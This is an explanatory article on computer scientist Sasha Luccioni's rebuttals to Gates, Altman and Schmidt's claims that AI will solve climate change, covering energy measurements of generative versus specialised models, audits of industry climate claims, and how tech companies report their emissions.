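# Sasha Luccioni's replies to claims that AI will solve climate change

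## What Gates, Altman and Schmidt claimed, and how Luccioni answered

Sasha Luccioni is a computer scientist who measures the energy use and greenhouse gas emissions of artificial intelligence. In 2024, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in different ways that AI's growing demand for electricity should not hold it back. Luccioni rejects the idea that AI will solve climate change, although she has worked for years to promote the uses of AI that help with it.

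Luccioni joined Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, in 2019, and TWIML's *Sasha Luccioni* lists her as a founding member of Climate Change AI, a nonprofit that encourages the use of machine learning on climate problems. She then became AI and climate lead at Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. She came to the company through BigScience, a project in which about a thousand researchers built a large language model on a public computing cluster in France. She did the project's carbon accounting and found that the processors doing the training used only about half of the energy, with the rest going to run the data centre around them. In May 2026 she and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, announced the Sustainable AI Group, a Montréal research and advisory firm where she is Chief Scientific Officer.

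A data centre is a building that houses computers and the equipment that cools them. Most AI runs in data centres on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games. Generative AI models produce new text, images, audio or video. Extractive models, the older kind, find an existing answer in stored text by turning the documents and the question into lists of numbers and looking for the closest match. A generative model composes its answer word by word, and each word takes computation, which is why Luccioni's team measured roughly thirty times the energy for answering the same question. Training means building a model from data, and for a large language model it can occupy a thousand GPUs for one to three months. Inference is each later use of the model. On Paris Marx's podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Luccioni estimated that inference has used more energy than training after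 200 to 500 million queries, depending on the size of the model. At the tens of millions of queries a day that she attributed to ChatGPT in 2024, that takes a couple of weeks.

### The three claims

Gates spoke first, in late June 2024, at a London summit of his climate investment fund, Breakthrough Energy. "Let's not go overboard on this," he told journalists. According to Mantel, in *Bill Gates misrepresents the power consumption of AI data centres*, he went on to say that data centres were "in the most extreme case, a 6% addition" to energy demand and "probably only 2% to 2.5%". Gates then asked whether AI would speed up a reduction of more than 6%, and answered "certainly".

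He expected AI to make technology and electricity grids more efficient, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI will be help rather than hindrance in hitting climate targets*. He also expected technology companies to draw investment into green electricity because they were willing to pay extra for it, according to The Decoder's *AI's electricity appetite isn't a threat, it's an opportunity for sustainability*. In a television interview with Bloomberg (2024) the same week, he said that AI would "pay for itself" in emissions, and that electric cars, heat pumps and green steel would add far more to electricity demand than data centres.

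This claim of a net saving could in principle be checked by comparing what data centres add with what AI saves elsewhere. Gates gave a figure only for what data centres add. The saving was a forecast, and he acknowledged that there was little to extrapolate from. MTV Lebanon's *Bill Gates says AI will make it easier to combat climate change* (2024) quotes him telling Sky News that AI had so far "played a fairly modest role" against climate change. Even the 6% figure is ambiguous. In the London quotation it is an addition to energy demand, while Bloomberg reported it as a possible future share of the world's electricity, up from about 2%.

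Gates had a financial interest in both sides of the comparison. The Oman Observer's *AI's insatiable energy use drives electricity demands* (2024), reprinted from The New York Times, pointed out that he remained a major Microsoft shareholder. His fund had also invested in more than a hundred companies working on the energy transition. He has since moved further from short-term targets. In an October 2025 memo, covered in Fortune's *Bill Gates says a 'doomsday' outlook on climate* (2025), he complained that a doomsday outlook puts too much attention on near-term emissions goals. Calma, a science reporter who found the memo jarring, noted that he wanted more effort put into fighting hunger and disease, and that he still expected AI to help.

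Altman's argument depends on a future breakthrough. In a September 2024 essay, he imagined "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" making possible "astounding triumphs", including "fixing the climate" and founding a space colony. Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes the passage as an example of Silicon Valley's wild optimism. Marx's notes to the July 2024 podcast summarise Altman as saying that if nobody develops an energy breakthrough to power AI, people could geoengineer the planet, meaning deliberately alter its climate. An audit could show Gates's claim to be false, but Altman's is much harder to test because he sets no date for his vision, so it is compatible with any amount of emissions in the meantime.

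Altman has invested in Helion, a startup trying to generate power by nuclear fusion. A court filing in May 2026 showed that he held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters, as cited in Goldman (2026), *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*. Altman testified that he had recused himself from negotiations with companies he had invested in, including Helion.

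He also argues from how little energy a single query uses. In a later essay he put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a second. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, compares this with Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt to Gemini and an outside estimate of about 0.3 for a typical query to one of OpenAI's models. The three figures are close enough to be believable for an ordinary chatbot answer, but AI's total energy use also depends on how many queries people send and what they ask for.

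Schmidt made his remarks in Washington on 1 October 2024, at an energy summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project. He funds this think tank, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. Asked whether his hopes for AI were compatible with climate targets, he replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because the world had not organised itself to do so. He granted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it."

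Schmidt's bet on AI looks low-risk only to someone who has accepted his fatalism about climate targets. He did not share Gates's view that the extra load was manageable. In Axios' *Race for the planet* (2024), he said that even the most optimistic gains in energy efficiency "will be swamped by the enormous needs of this new technology". That is hard to reconcile with Gates's hope that AI would shrink data centres' share of demand by making them more efficient. The weak point in Schmidt's argument is the step from missed targets to unconstrained growth. Warming increases with total emissions, so missing a target narrowly does less damage than missing it by a wide margin, and extra emissions still do harm after the target has been missed. Axios made a different objection, that if the bet fails there will be no time to try anything else.

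Axios also described Schmidt as a longtime donor to environmental causes, so indifference is unlikely to explain his remarks. His financial interest in AI was large at the time and has become more direct. He now chairs Bolt Data & Energy, a company that plans to supply AI data centres in West Texas with land, power and water. Blum (2026) reports in *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business* that Bolt will start with natural gas, grow to one gigawatt and eventually aim for ten, adding wind, solar, batteries and later nuclear power. Schmidt told Blum that he wanted to minimise the climate impact.

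Schmidt's public arguments have meanwhile turned to energy supply. *we need the energy in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever* (Johnson, 2025), a hostile newsletter, took its headline from his appearance at a congressional hearing in April 2025. In March 2026, in *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions*, Schmidt (2026) urged technology companies to build data centres next to their own power sources, which is close to what Bolt does. His reasons were household electricity bills and competition with other countries, and he did not mention climate goals.

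### Her replies

Luccioni's fullest reply is her interview with Marx in July 2024, a few weeks after Gates's London remarks. In it, she responds to Gates's claim. Because the interview came before Altman's essay and Schmidt's appearance in Washington, she addresses Altman only on the energy breakthrough and does not discuss Schmidt.

Marx put a stronger version of Gates's view to her, that governments need not be concerned because good enough AI tools would solve the climate problem themselves. Luccioni acknowledged that AI can help with real climate problems, but said it was a small part of the solution in the most successful cases she had seen. In those cases, she said, people who already understood the problem did the rest and used AI to improve their work. She objected to the picture of AI as "a standalone tool that will solve climate change, because that's just false".

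That answer rebuts Marx's version more thoroughly than Gates's. Gates had said that AI would save more energy than it used, which could be true even if AI never worked alone. Luccioni's next remark addresses his claim more directly. She said that when she raises AI's footprint, people tell her that AI is improving climate models, but this does not change the fact that energy demand is growing out of proportion to any efficiency gained that way. She called the two "separate discussions". If she is right about the proportions, AI will not produce the net saving Gates predicted. However, she gave no figures for them in the interview, and better climate models are an easy example to rebut, since their main use is to predict the climate and they save little energy directly.

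Luccioni was sarcastic about Altman. She imagined him announcing that AI needs an energy revolution and that he was "very conveniently" investing in the nuclear company that would bring it about, so nobody needed to discuss energy use in the meantime. His stake in Helion gives the jibe some support, but he could still be right that fusion will work, and Luccioni did not argue that it would fail. She complained that people in her technology circles always treat the fix as imminent and use that as a reason not to talk about emissions today.

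She sees the same habit on a larger scale in talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people across almost any intellectual task. Marx asked whether companies build ever larger models, marketed as general-purpose, because they believe in AGI or because it suits them to say they do. Luccioni thought that AGI was mostly a distraction, and also a way to avoid regulation. If people think a company is about to build something that will solve every problem, its energy use and labour practices seem minor. She is guessing at motives here, and many people in the field sincerely believe in AGI, but she had some direct experience to go on. She used to ask other researchers to publish how much computation their papers had required, and by 2024 some were telling her that it didn't matter because they were working on AGI.

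In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus, a scientist and writer who doubts much of what the industry promises, cited Luccioni among the critics. He objected that Schmidt had lumped different kinds of AI together. He thought specialised systems might help with the climate, while generative AI was using the power and attracting the money. Luccioni made much the same point when Rana el Kaliouby asked her, in the Masters of Scale podcast episode *The hidden environmental costs of a single AI prompt*, whether AI was a net positive for the climate. She answered that models for jobs such as detecting methane leaks can run on a laptop or a phone and are plainly worth having, but that large language models and chatbots "have yet to prove their worth" against climate change. That would make Schmidt's bet a poor one even for someone who shared his pessimism about the targets,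 because the money would be going to the wrong kind of AI.

### What she asks for

Luccioni does not tell people to give up AI. She thinks that would be unfair, because people who search with Google often get a generative answer without asking for one, much as someone in the countryside without buses has little choice but to buy a car. She uses ChatGPT herself to brainstorm titles for her papers. In the July interview she said the responsibility lies first with providers, who should state the energy use or carbon emissions of a search or chatbot exchange so that users can decide for themselves. She also wanted Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, to publish a carbon assessment of its GPUs, which it had not done despite years of requests from her. Companies say such numbers are trade secrets. Luccioni replies that nobody could reconstruct a language model from a rough figure for its size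 and computation, because they would also need the code and data.

Her second demand is energy ratings. At Hugging Face she led a project that tested hundreds of models and ranked them by the energy they use for a given task. She and her colleagues chose rankings because few people know how to interpret a figure in kilowatt-hours. With a ranking, a buyer might notice that one model is 99% accurate while another reaches 97 or 98% on a tenth of the energy, and decide that the added accuracy isn't worth the extra energy.

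The method is hard to apply to the most popular models because their owners do not let outsiders measure them. In September 2026, Luccioni's new firm published a dashboard that indirectly estimates the relative energy use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), the larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI were estimated to use nearly four times as much energy on average as their smaller ones, and no AI company had published a comparison of its own. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap that he hoped any provider who thought the estimates were wrong would prove it with data. Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours is an average over all ChatGPT queries, so it does not help customers choose between models.

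The third is digital sobriety, a term Luccioni heard in France and uses to mean asking whether a task needs a new phone or a chatbot before turning to one. She applies it to her own tasks, judging that making a new picture needs generative AI, while identifying a bird or finding a recipe needs only a search engine or a book.

Since 2024 she has put more emphasis on customers, especially companies. She told Goldman that demand from buyers may change the industry more than criticism alone, and that many firms could meet their needs with small specialised models, some of which would run on their own premises. Her firm advises companies on such choices, so she too now has a commercial interest in the argument, though she made its main points well before the firm existed.

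Luccioni makes three arguments against the claim that AI will solve climate change. First, the AI that helps the climate is mostly different from the AI that drives energy demand, so the benefits of one don't excuse the harm done by the other. Second, emissions are rising now, while the promised savings are in the future. Third, efficiency gains may not lower total emissions, because people may use much more AI as it becomes cheaper and more capable.

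## Which kind of AI helps the climate, and which kind uses the energy

Luccioni distinguished between the two kinds of AI in February 2026, when she commented on an audit of the technology industry's climate claims. e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing* quotes her as saying that the AI that is relatively bad for the planet is "mostly generative AI and large language models", while the AI that people call good for it is often "predictive models, extractive models, or old-school AI models". A predictive model estimates something unknown, such as tomorrow's output from a wind farm.

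David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded Climate Change AI, goes further than Luccioni. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) quotes a social media post in which he complained about the sales pitch that AI uses a lot of energy but also helps the climate. He wrote that the AI that helps is generally very different from the AI that uses the energy, and added, "We can have the former without the latter." Rolnick's conclusion could be wrong even if Luccioni's description were right, for instance if income from chatbots paid for the climate tools.

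Rolnick was the lead author of "Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning" (2019), the paper that set out the field, and Luccioni was one of his many co-authors. The paper lists ways machine learning might cut emissions or help people adapt to a warmer climate. It came out three years before ChatGPT, so they did not think such work depended on chatbots. But the paper describes possibilities, and measured results are harder to find.

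### Targeted uses with measured results

Aviation provides one of the better-measured examples. Contrails, the clouds that form behind aircraft, can trap heat, especially at night. In *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026) tested a way to prevent them on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. They used a model trained on satellite images to predict from weather forecasts where contrails would form. If the cost was reasonable, flight-planning software then offered dispatchers a route that avoided those regions.

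The researchers randomly assigned pairs of cities to the treatment or control group and checked the results by satellite. Contrail formation was 11.6% lower across the 1,232 flights eligible for avoidance than in the control group, and 62% lower on the 112 flights that followed an avoidance plan as intended. Fuel use did not differ significantly between the groups.

The 11.6% figure is the safer one, because the flights that dispatchers chose for the new plans may have differed from the rest. It is low mainly because dispatchers released an avoidance plan for only about 15% of eligible flights. That fits Luccioni's remark to Marx that AI is a small part of the solution in successful projects. The trial measured the length of visible contrails, so it does not give a saving in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

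Cooling large buildings is another example. In 2022, Google DeepMind reported that a control system trained by trial and error cut cooling energy by about 9% at one site and 13% at another in live tests with the building-equipment company Trane.

A targeted model can also raise emissions. In December 2026, *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (Roberts, 2026) discussed new research on the custom AI tools that technology companies build to help oil companies pump more oil at lower cost. Luccioni's distinction is therefore a better guide to how much energy AI uses than to what people do with it.

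### Why generating an answer costs more than finding one

In *Generative AI is a Climate Disaster*, the July 2024 interview with Marx on Tech Won't Save Us, Luccioni used the question "What is the capital of Canada?" to explain the difference in energy use.

An extractive search system does most of its work before anyone asks, because it has already turned the stored documents into lists of numbers, called vectors. The closest match to a question is the document whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the question's own. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is

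cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This takes little more than multiplication and addition, so a computer can quickly compare a question with many documents. The system then returns a passage that contains the word "Ottawa". Luccioni built systems like this in her first job, and she said they could run on a laptop.

A generative model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through all of its layers. It then calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, perhaps "The". It adds that token to the text and repeats the process to get "capital", and so on until it has written "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which takes at least six rounds of calculation. The energy for a response is roughly the energy needed to process the question, plus the number of tokens in the answer multiplied by the energy per token. Larger models generally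 use more energy per token.

Luccioni's second objection to using generative models for search was that they produce probable text, which is not always true, whereas an extractive system can show the user where its answer came from.

### "Power Hungry Processing" and the thirty-fold figure

In *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell compared the energy used by models built for one task with the energy used by general-purpose models. They tested 88 models on ten tasks. For each task, they chose the most downloaded models on Hugging Face built for it. They also ran eight general-purpose models, from the Flan-T5 and BLOOMz families, on three of the tasks (classifying text, answering questions and summarising).

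Each model handled 1,000 queries from each of three datasets, and the researchers repeated every run ten times. They used Nvidia A100 GPUs in an Amazon data centre in Oregon. They recorded the energy used by the processors and memory with CodeCarbon, a free software tool that Luccioni helped to develop, according to Maui News' *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI* (2026).

The models built for a single task gave these averages:

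| Task | Energy per 1,000 queries (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Classifying text | 0.002 |
| Extracting an answer from a text | 0.003 |
| Classifying images | 0.007 |
| Generating text | 0.047 |
| Summarising text | 0.049 |
| Generating images | 2.907 |

On average, generating an image took more than a thousand times as much energy as classifying a piece of text. Energy use varied widely between models, especially for images, where the least efficient model used about half a smartphone charge per picture.

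The claim that generative AI uses thirty times more energy probably comes from the question-answering results. On a set of science questions, the most efficient specialised models emitted 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 1,000 queries, while general-purpose models emitted about 10 grams. All the models ran on the same electricity grid, so the energy ratio is about the same as the emissions ratio, a little over thirty.

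Other comparisons in the paper give smaller ratios. For question answering, a specialised version of Google's BERT emitted 0.70 grams per 1,000 queries, while two small general-purpose models each emitted about 2.35 grams, a little over three times as much. For classifying text, two larger general-purpose models emitted roughly eight and fifteen times as much as a specialised one. The gap was also modest for summarising, where general-purpose models emitted 20 to 30 grams and specialised ones 4 to 10, because specialised summarisers also have to write text.

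The general-purpose models answered the science questions in about one to five tokens, so long answers cannot explain the thirty-fold gap. The BERT model is similar in size to the two small general-purpose models, so the threefold difference between them is closer to the extra energy needed just to generate an answer. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from using a bigger model.

NDTV's *Generative AI Uses More Energy, Is 'Accelerating Climate Crisis'* reported the figure as thirty times more energy than a traditional search engine, but Luccioni and colleagues measured specialised question-answering models, not a search engine. Those models picked the answer out of a passage they were given, while a search engine has to find the passage first.

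The general-purpose models, which used more energy, were also more accurate on average at classifying text, although the researchers warned that the two kinds were hard to compare fairly. The researchers saw the benefit of models that can do many tasks, but found no convincing evidence that such models were needed for well-defined jobs such as web search.

### What newer measurements add

The study used open models that were already old in 2024, and the largest of its general-purpose models had 11 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers ran queries one at a time, whereas commercial services process many together to save energy. Their readings also included the idle power of the other GPUs in the same machine.

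*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, running on Nvidia's newer B200 chips with reasoning switched off, used 95 joules to generate a whole text response. In 2023, Luccioni's team measured an average of about 170 joules for only ten tokens, from much smaller models. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the absolute figures from 2023 are clearly a poor guide to current systems.

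The amount of energy AI uses still depends on the task. Many newer models can reason, meaning they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The same Qwen model used 2,192 joules per response when it reasoned through problem-solving tasks, 23 times as much. Each token took about twice the energy, which implies that the responses were about eleven times as long.

Luccioni's ranking project, the AI Energy Score, produced a similar result. In December 2025, she and Gamazaychikov reported that reasoning models used about thirty times as much energy on average as models that lacked reasoning or had it switched off. Unlike the earlier figure, this one compares two ways of generating text and does not involve extraction.

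Newer evidence also supports specialised models. UNESCO and University College London reported in 2025 that small models suited to tasks such as translation or summarising could use up to 90% less energy than large general-purpose ones. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) tested models on a real task from the German Environment Agency, sorting 378 public comments about a nuclear waste site into 14 topics. They used half the comments to train simple statistical classifiers and the other half to test them. Large language models used far more energy than the classifiers and were no more accurate, and the reasoning models used the most energy and did poorly. The language models were at a disadvantage because they had no training examples from the dataset, but an office that has already sorted a few hundred comments can train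 a classifier with little energy.

Ready-made alternatives often exist. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) counted 5,134 image classification models on Hugging Face alone, with different trade-offs between performance and energy use.

However, energy per query can make a small model look more efficient than it is. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a measure that Panigrahy and Tyagi proposed for AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. They divide the energy of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of goals achieved. If a small model uses a tenth of a large model's energy per attempt, and users keep retrying until it succeeds, it uses more energy per goal once its success rate falls below a tenth of the large model's. No small model can do the hardest tasks at all, so users can't save energy on those by switching to one.

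### An audit of the industry's climate claims

Energy measurements cover only half of Luccioni's distinction. To test the other half, Ketan Joshi, a clean energy analyst, checked which kind of AI the industry's climate claims were about. He reviewed eight prominent documents, including two chapters of an International Energy Agency report, an academic article by Nicholas Stern and colleagues, and publications by Google and Microsoft. In September and October 2025, he classified each claim that AI reduces emissions according to the type of AI and the evidence behind the claim.

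Joshi classed 150 of the 154 claims as about traditional AI and only four as about consumer generative AI, such as chatbots. All four came from a Microsoft document published in 2023. One was that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, let developers write code up to 55% faster, which is a gain in speed rather than a reduction in emissions. Joshi found no example of a consumer generative system producing a verifiable and substantial cut in emissions.

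He also cites a study by the energy equipment company Schneider Electric, in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030, depending on the scenario. This and the count of claims support Luccioni's description. However, the energy figures are projections, and the big technology companies do not publish how much of their growing energy demand comes from AI.

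The evidence for traditional AI was often weak too. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Google said that its tool for mapping rooftops helped partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. Joshi found in the footnotes that this figure was the total saving from the solar panels, most of which might have been installed without the tool. Google told the press that its estimates are based on a robust process and the best available science.

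Campaign groups including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Climate Action Against Disinformation commissioned the audit, and its title makes its position clear. Joshi published his full list of claims, so others can check his coding. A bigger limitation is that he counted claims instead of measuring emissions savings, so the audit would not show whether one successful use cut emissions more than a hundred minor ones. Michael Khoo went beyond the audit when he said, in Climate Action Against Disinformation's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate did not cite any*, that generative AI's energy use far outweighs any climate benefits.

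Joshi's categories also favour his result. He classified narrow generative systems as "traditional", including models that propose new chemical structures and a chatbot trained only on climate science reports, because companies deploy them on a much smaller scale than ChatGPT. That is reasonable if the concern is energy, but it means he compared consumer chatbots with everything else, whereas Luccioni distinguishes generative models from older kinds. If a generative model discovered a better battery material, that would count against her version of the claim but support his.

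### Whether general-purpose models have changed the picture

In the 2024 interview, Luccioni suspected that ChatGPT had passed professional exams because study materials were in its training data. She also called the supposed need for general-purpose models part of the marketing around generative AI. These doubts are out of date, because general-purpose models have since proved major theorems that had no known proof to memorise, and they do a growing share of AI research.

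A proof does not lower emissions, so it is not evidence that such models help the climate. To show that a model lowers emissions, somebody would have to compare emissions with and without it, as the airline trial did for contrails.

Google DeepMind built the AI agent AlphaEvolve on Gemini, a family of general-purpose models, and uses it to write and improve computer programs. In 2025 the company said that a scheduling method written by AlphaEvolve was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This is a real saving from a general-purpose model, but it is in computing capacity, which Google can use to run more AI.

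The investor Andrew Beebe argues in Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) that people in climate technology have paid too much attention to AI's energy demand. His first example is the contrail trial, which used a model built for that one job, so it supports Luccioni's distinction at least as well as it supports his optimism.

In materials and fusion research, measured cuts in emissions would take years to appear even if the models were already very useful. A model might suggest a better battery material in a day, but emissions fall only after people have made it, tested it, built factories and replaced something dirtier. Savings on electricity grids could be measured sooner, because an operator can compare how much fuel its power stations burn with and without new software. A lack of measured savings is therefore stronger evidence that AI isn't helping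 in grid management than in materials research.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

The best argument against Rolnick's conclusion is that income from chatbots pays for chips and research that climate projects also use, so slowing chatbots would slow climate projects too. In Luccioni's own experiment, the specialised and general-purpose models ran on identical GPUs. Some of her most efficient models came from BERT, a Google language model that uses the transformer, the same basic design as the models behind ChatGPT. Google is one of the biggest investors in generative AI, and its researchers helped to run the contrail trial. General-purpose models also write a great deal of software now, so a climate researcher may well use one to build a small forecasting model.

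This shows that the two kinds of AI have a common history and still share resources, but not that climate tools need chatbots to keep growing at their present rate. A researcher can use a large model once to write a small one, then run the small one millions of times using very little energy.

Sharing resources also means competing for them. Luccioni told Marx that graduate students could once train a model on a laptop and submit the work to a leading conference, but many academics now depend on large technology companies for computing power. Joshi says the data centre boom has drawn finance, batteries and wind turbines, among other things, away from the energy transition.

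Rolnick's claim holds up well for the climate tools that exist today. It is weaker for discoveries that would require building the largest models. Even then, a company could give scientists those models without also using them to answer every web search.

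## Her evidence that emissions are rising

Luccioni's second argument is that emissions are rising now, whatever AI may save later. "We are accelerating the climate crisis," she said in AFP's *AI is 'accelerating the climate crisis,' expert warns* (September 2024). Her evidence came mostly from the technology companies' own sustainability reports.

### The company figures since 2024

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, cited rising emissions at three companies. Google's emissions had risen 48% since 2019, which it attributed mainly to data centres using more energy. Microsoft's had risen 29.1% since 2020 as it invested in infrastructure for "new technologies". Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported a rise of 32.6% over 2021. In the quoted explanations, only Baidu named language models as a cause.

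Google's emissions rose 11% in 2024 and another 18% in 2025. That put them more than 80% above 2019, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026). The 2025 increase was the largest Google has reported, and it came largely from manufacturing chips, servers and other AI hardware, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google's electricity use rose 37% that year, yet its reported emissions from electricity fell 3%. These totals are incomplete because Google leaves out some of its parent company's purchases when it counts emissions towards its goals, according to ESG Dive.

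Microsoft's trend is harder to follow because the company revises its earlier figures. Its *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) put emissions 23.4% above 2020, an apparent improvement on the earlier figure of 29.1%. Its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) recalculates the whole series and shows a rise instead, with emissions about 25% above 2020 in fiscal 2023, 26% in fiscal 2024 and 57.5% in fiscal 2025, which ended in June 2025.

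Microsoft attributed the last of those jumps to new data centres and a pause in buying some renewable energy credits, Day (2026) reported in *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom*. Its total emissions rose by about 4.1 million tonnes that year, including a rise of 2.4 million tonnes in reported emissions from purchased electricity, which the pause affected. Without the rise in that category, the total would have increased by about 10% instead of 25%.

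Baidu is the exception. DitchCarbon, a company that compiles emissions data, puts Baidu's total emissions at 1.8 million tonnes in 2021, 2.2 million in 2022, and about the same in 2023 and 2024. By these figures, most of the rise came before Baidu launched its chatbot in 2023, so the rise is weak evidence about generative AI's effect on emissions.

### How a company can report clean power while burning gas

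Electricity from a wind farm mixes with other electricity on the grid, so nobody can trace it to a particular building. Companies claim it through contracts. A renewable energy certificate represents one megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable generation, and the owner of a wind farm can sell it separately from the electricity. A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy what a project generates, for up to 20 years.

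Companies report their electricity emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies their electricity use by the local grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. The market-based method first subtracts the clean power they have bought through contracts or certificates, even if they didn't physically use it.

Suppose a data centre uses 100,000 MWh in a year, on a grid that emits an average of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If the owner buys certificates for 90,000 MWh, only 10,000 MWh remain to count, and its market-based emissions are 4,000 tonnes. The effect on the atmosphere depends on what the owner bought:

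| Purchase | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based (tonnes) | Emissions prevented (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Certificates from an existing wind farm | 40,000 | 4,000 | About 0 |
| Output of a new wind farm that needed the contract | 40,000 | 4,000 | Up to 36,000 |

In the second case the gas plants burn as much gas as before. Luccioni objects to this accounting. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues argue that certificates let companies significantly under-report their AI's emissions, and they want location-based reporting to be mandatory.

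Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives 15.1 million tonnes for 2025 by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one. The same schedule states that Alphabet procured 100% of its electricity from renewable sources. The 100% figure is an annual total, so surplus solar power bought at noon can offset gas-fired power used at night. It also includes renewable power that was already on local grids. According to S&P Global (2026), carbon-free sources supplied 65% of the power for Google's data centres in 2025.

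Defenders of the companies reply that purchase agreements pay for new wind and solar farms. A developer with a guaranteed buyer can borrow more easily, as Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge. They note that four technology companies accounted for almost 30% of corporate purchase agreements signed in 2020. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* counts nearly 35 gigawatts of new clean capacity contracted since 2010. Location-based accounting gives a company almost no credit for such contracts, as the last row of the table shows, so it would not be a fair measure on its own.

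Microsoft has partly conceded her point about certificates. According to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), the company stopped buying certificates that add no new generation so that it could spend on projects that do. That decision, which Luccioni would presumably welcome, sharply raised its reported emissions. By the location-based method, which the pause did not affect, its electricity emissions rose 21% that year and have nearly tripled since 2020.

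Purchase agreements are a weaker response to her argument about timing, because about half of the carbon-free capacity Microsoft has contracted is still in planning, according to S&P Global (2026), while its data centres are already drawing power. In June 2026 Microsoft also agreed to take electricity from a huge gas-fired plant Chevron plans to build in West Texas. Google has not ruled out gas for new data centres.

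### How much of the growth is AI

Company totals also cover email, video, cloud storage, offices and, in Microsoft's case, game consoles. Microsoft's revenue almost doubled between fiscal 2020 and 2025, so its emissions might have grown without AI. But its electricity use more than tripled, so it used 131 MWh per million dollars of revenue in 2025, up from 75 in 2020. AI is the obvious possible cause, though the increase began before ChatGPT came out.

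The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI facilities accounting for roughly three quarters of the increase, or nearly 400 TWh a year.

The 2025 total is an estimate, because many operators do not publish their electricity use, but its order of magnitude is fairly reliable. The projection is much less certain. It is based on governments keeping to their stated policies, and the IEA itself expects that developers will not build every planned project, because grid connections, memory chips and power equipment are in short supply. AI's share is also uncertain, because the same building often runs AI alongside other work.

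Alex de Vries-Gao, a Dutch researcher, has estimated that AI alone emitted between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. He worked largely from the supply of AI chips, because technology companies do not report figures for AI separately. At about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, his range corresponds to roughly 80 to 200 TWh, or between a sixth and two fifths of the IEA's total. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the industry knows how many of these chips were running, or how hard. The estimate excludes emissions from making the chips.

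### Small shares and false alarms

Even the top of that range is about 0.2% of the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. All data centres together use less than 2% of the world's electricity. Some people conclude that AI deserves no special attention. In a 2024 essay that Luccioni and colleagues quote, Daniel Castro compared AI's energy use with that of watching television and microwaving popcorn.

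They answer that AI already does more than trivial harm to the environment, and that society can decide which uses are worth the energy when energy is limited. They also expect AI to change the economy in ways that a microwave oven does not. They do not dispute the percentages in these replies. The growth rate is a better answer, because at 37% a year Google's electricity use doubles in a little over two years. The world average also hides local strain. They say data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, for example, use a quarter of the state's energy.

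Forecasts based on growth rates have been wrong before, however. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrongly predicted in Forbes that half of the American grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet examined such forecasts in 2021 and blamed poor data and methods that overlooked improvements in efficiency. Masanet and others had found that computing in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose by only about 6%.

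Luccioni and her co-authors call Koomey and Masanet's argument cogent and agree that better data is needed, but reply that AI may not follow the same path. Their own paper cites an IEA forecast that data centres' electricity demand would more than double by 2026. The IEA now expects demand to reach about 1,000 TWh in 2030, so the earlier forecast was years too early, even allowing for the cryptocurrency mining it included.

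The direction was right, though, because efficiency kept pace with demand between 2010 and 2018 and no longer does at Google and Microsoft. Koomey himself has become more worried. In *Our new article in Joule* (Koomey, 2024), he, Masanet and Nuoa Lei point to cryptocurrency mining, whose electricity use grew moderately for years and then shot up while analysts struggled to explain it. They think AI data centres could grow much more.

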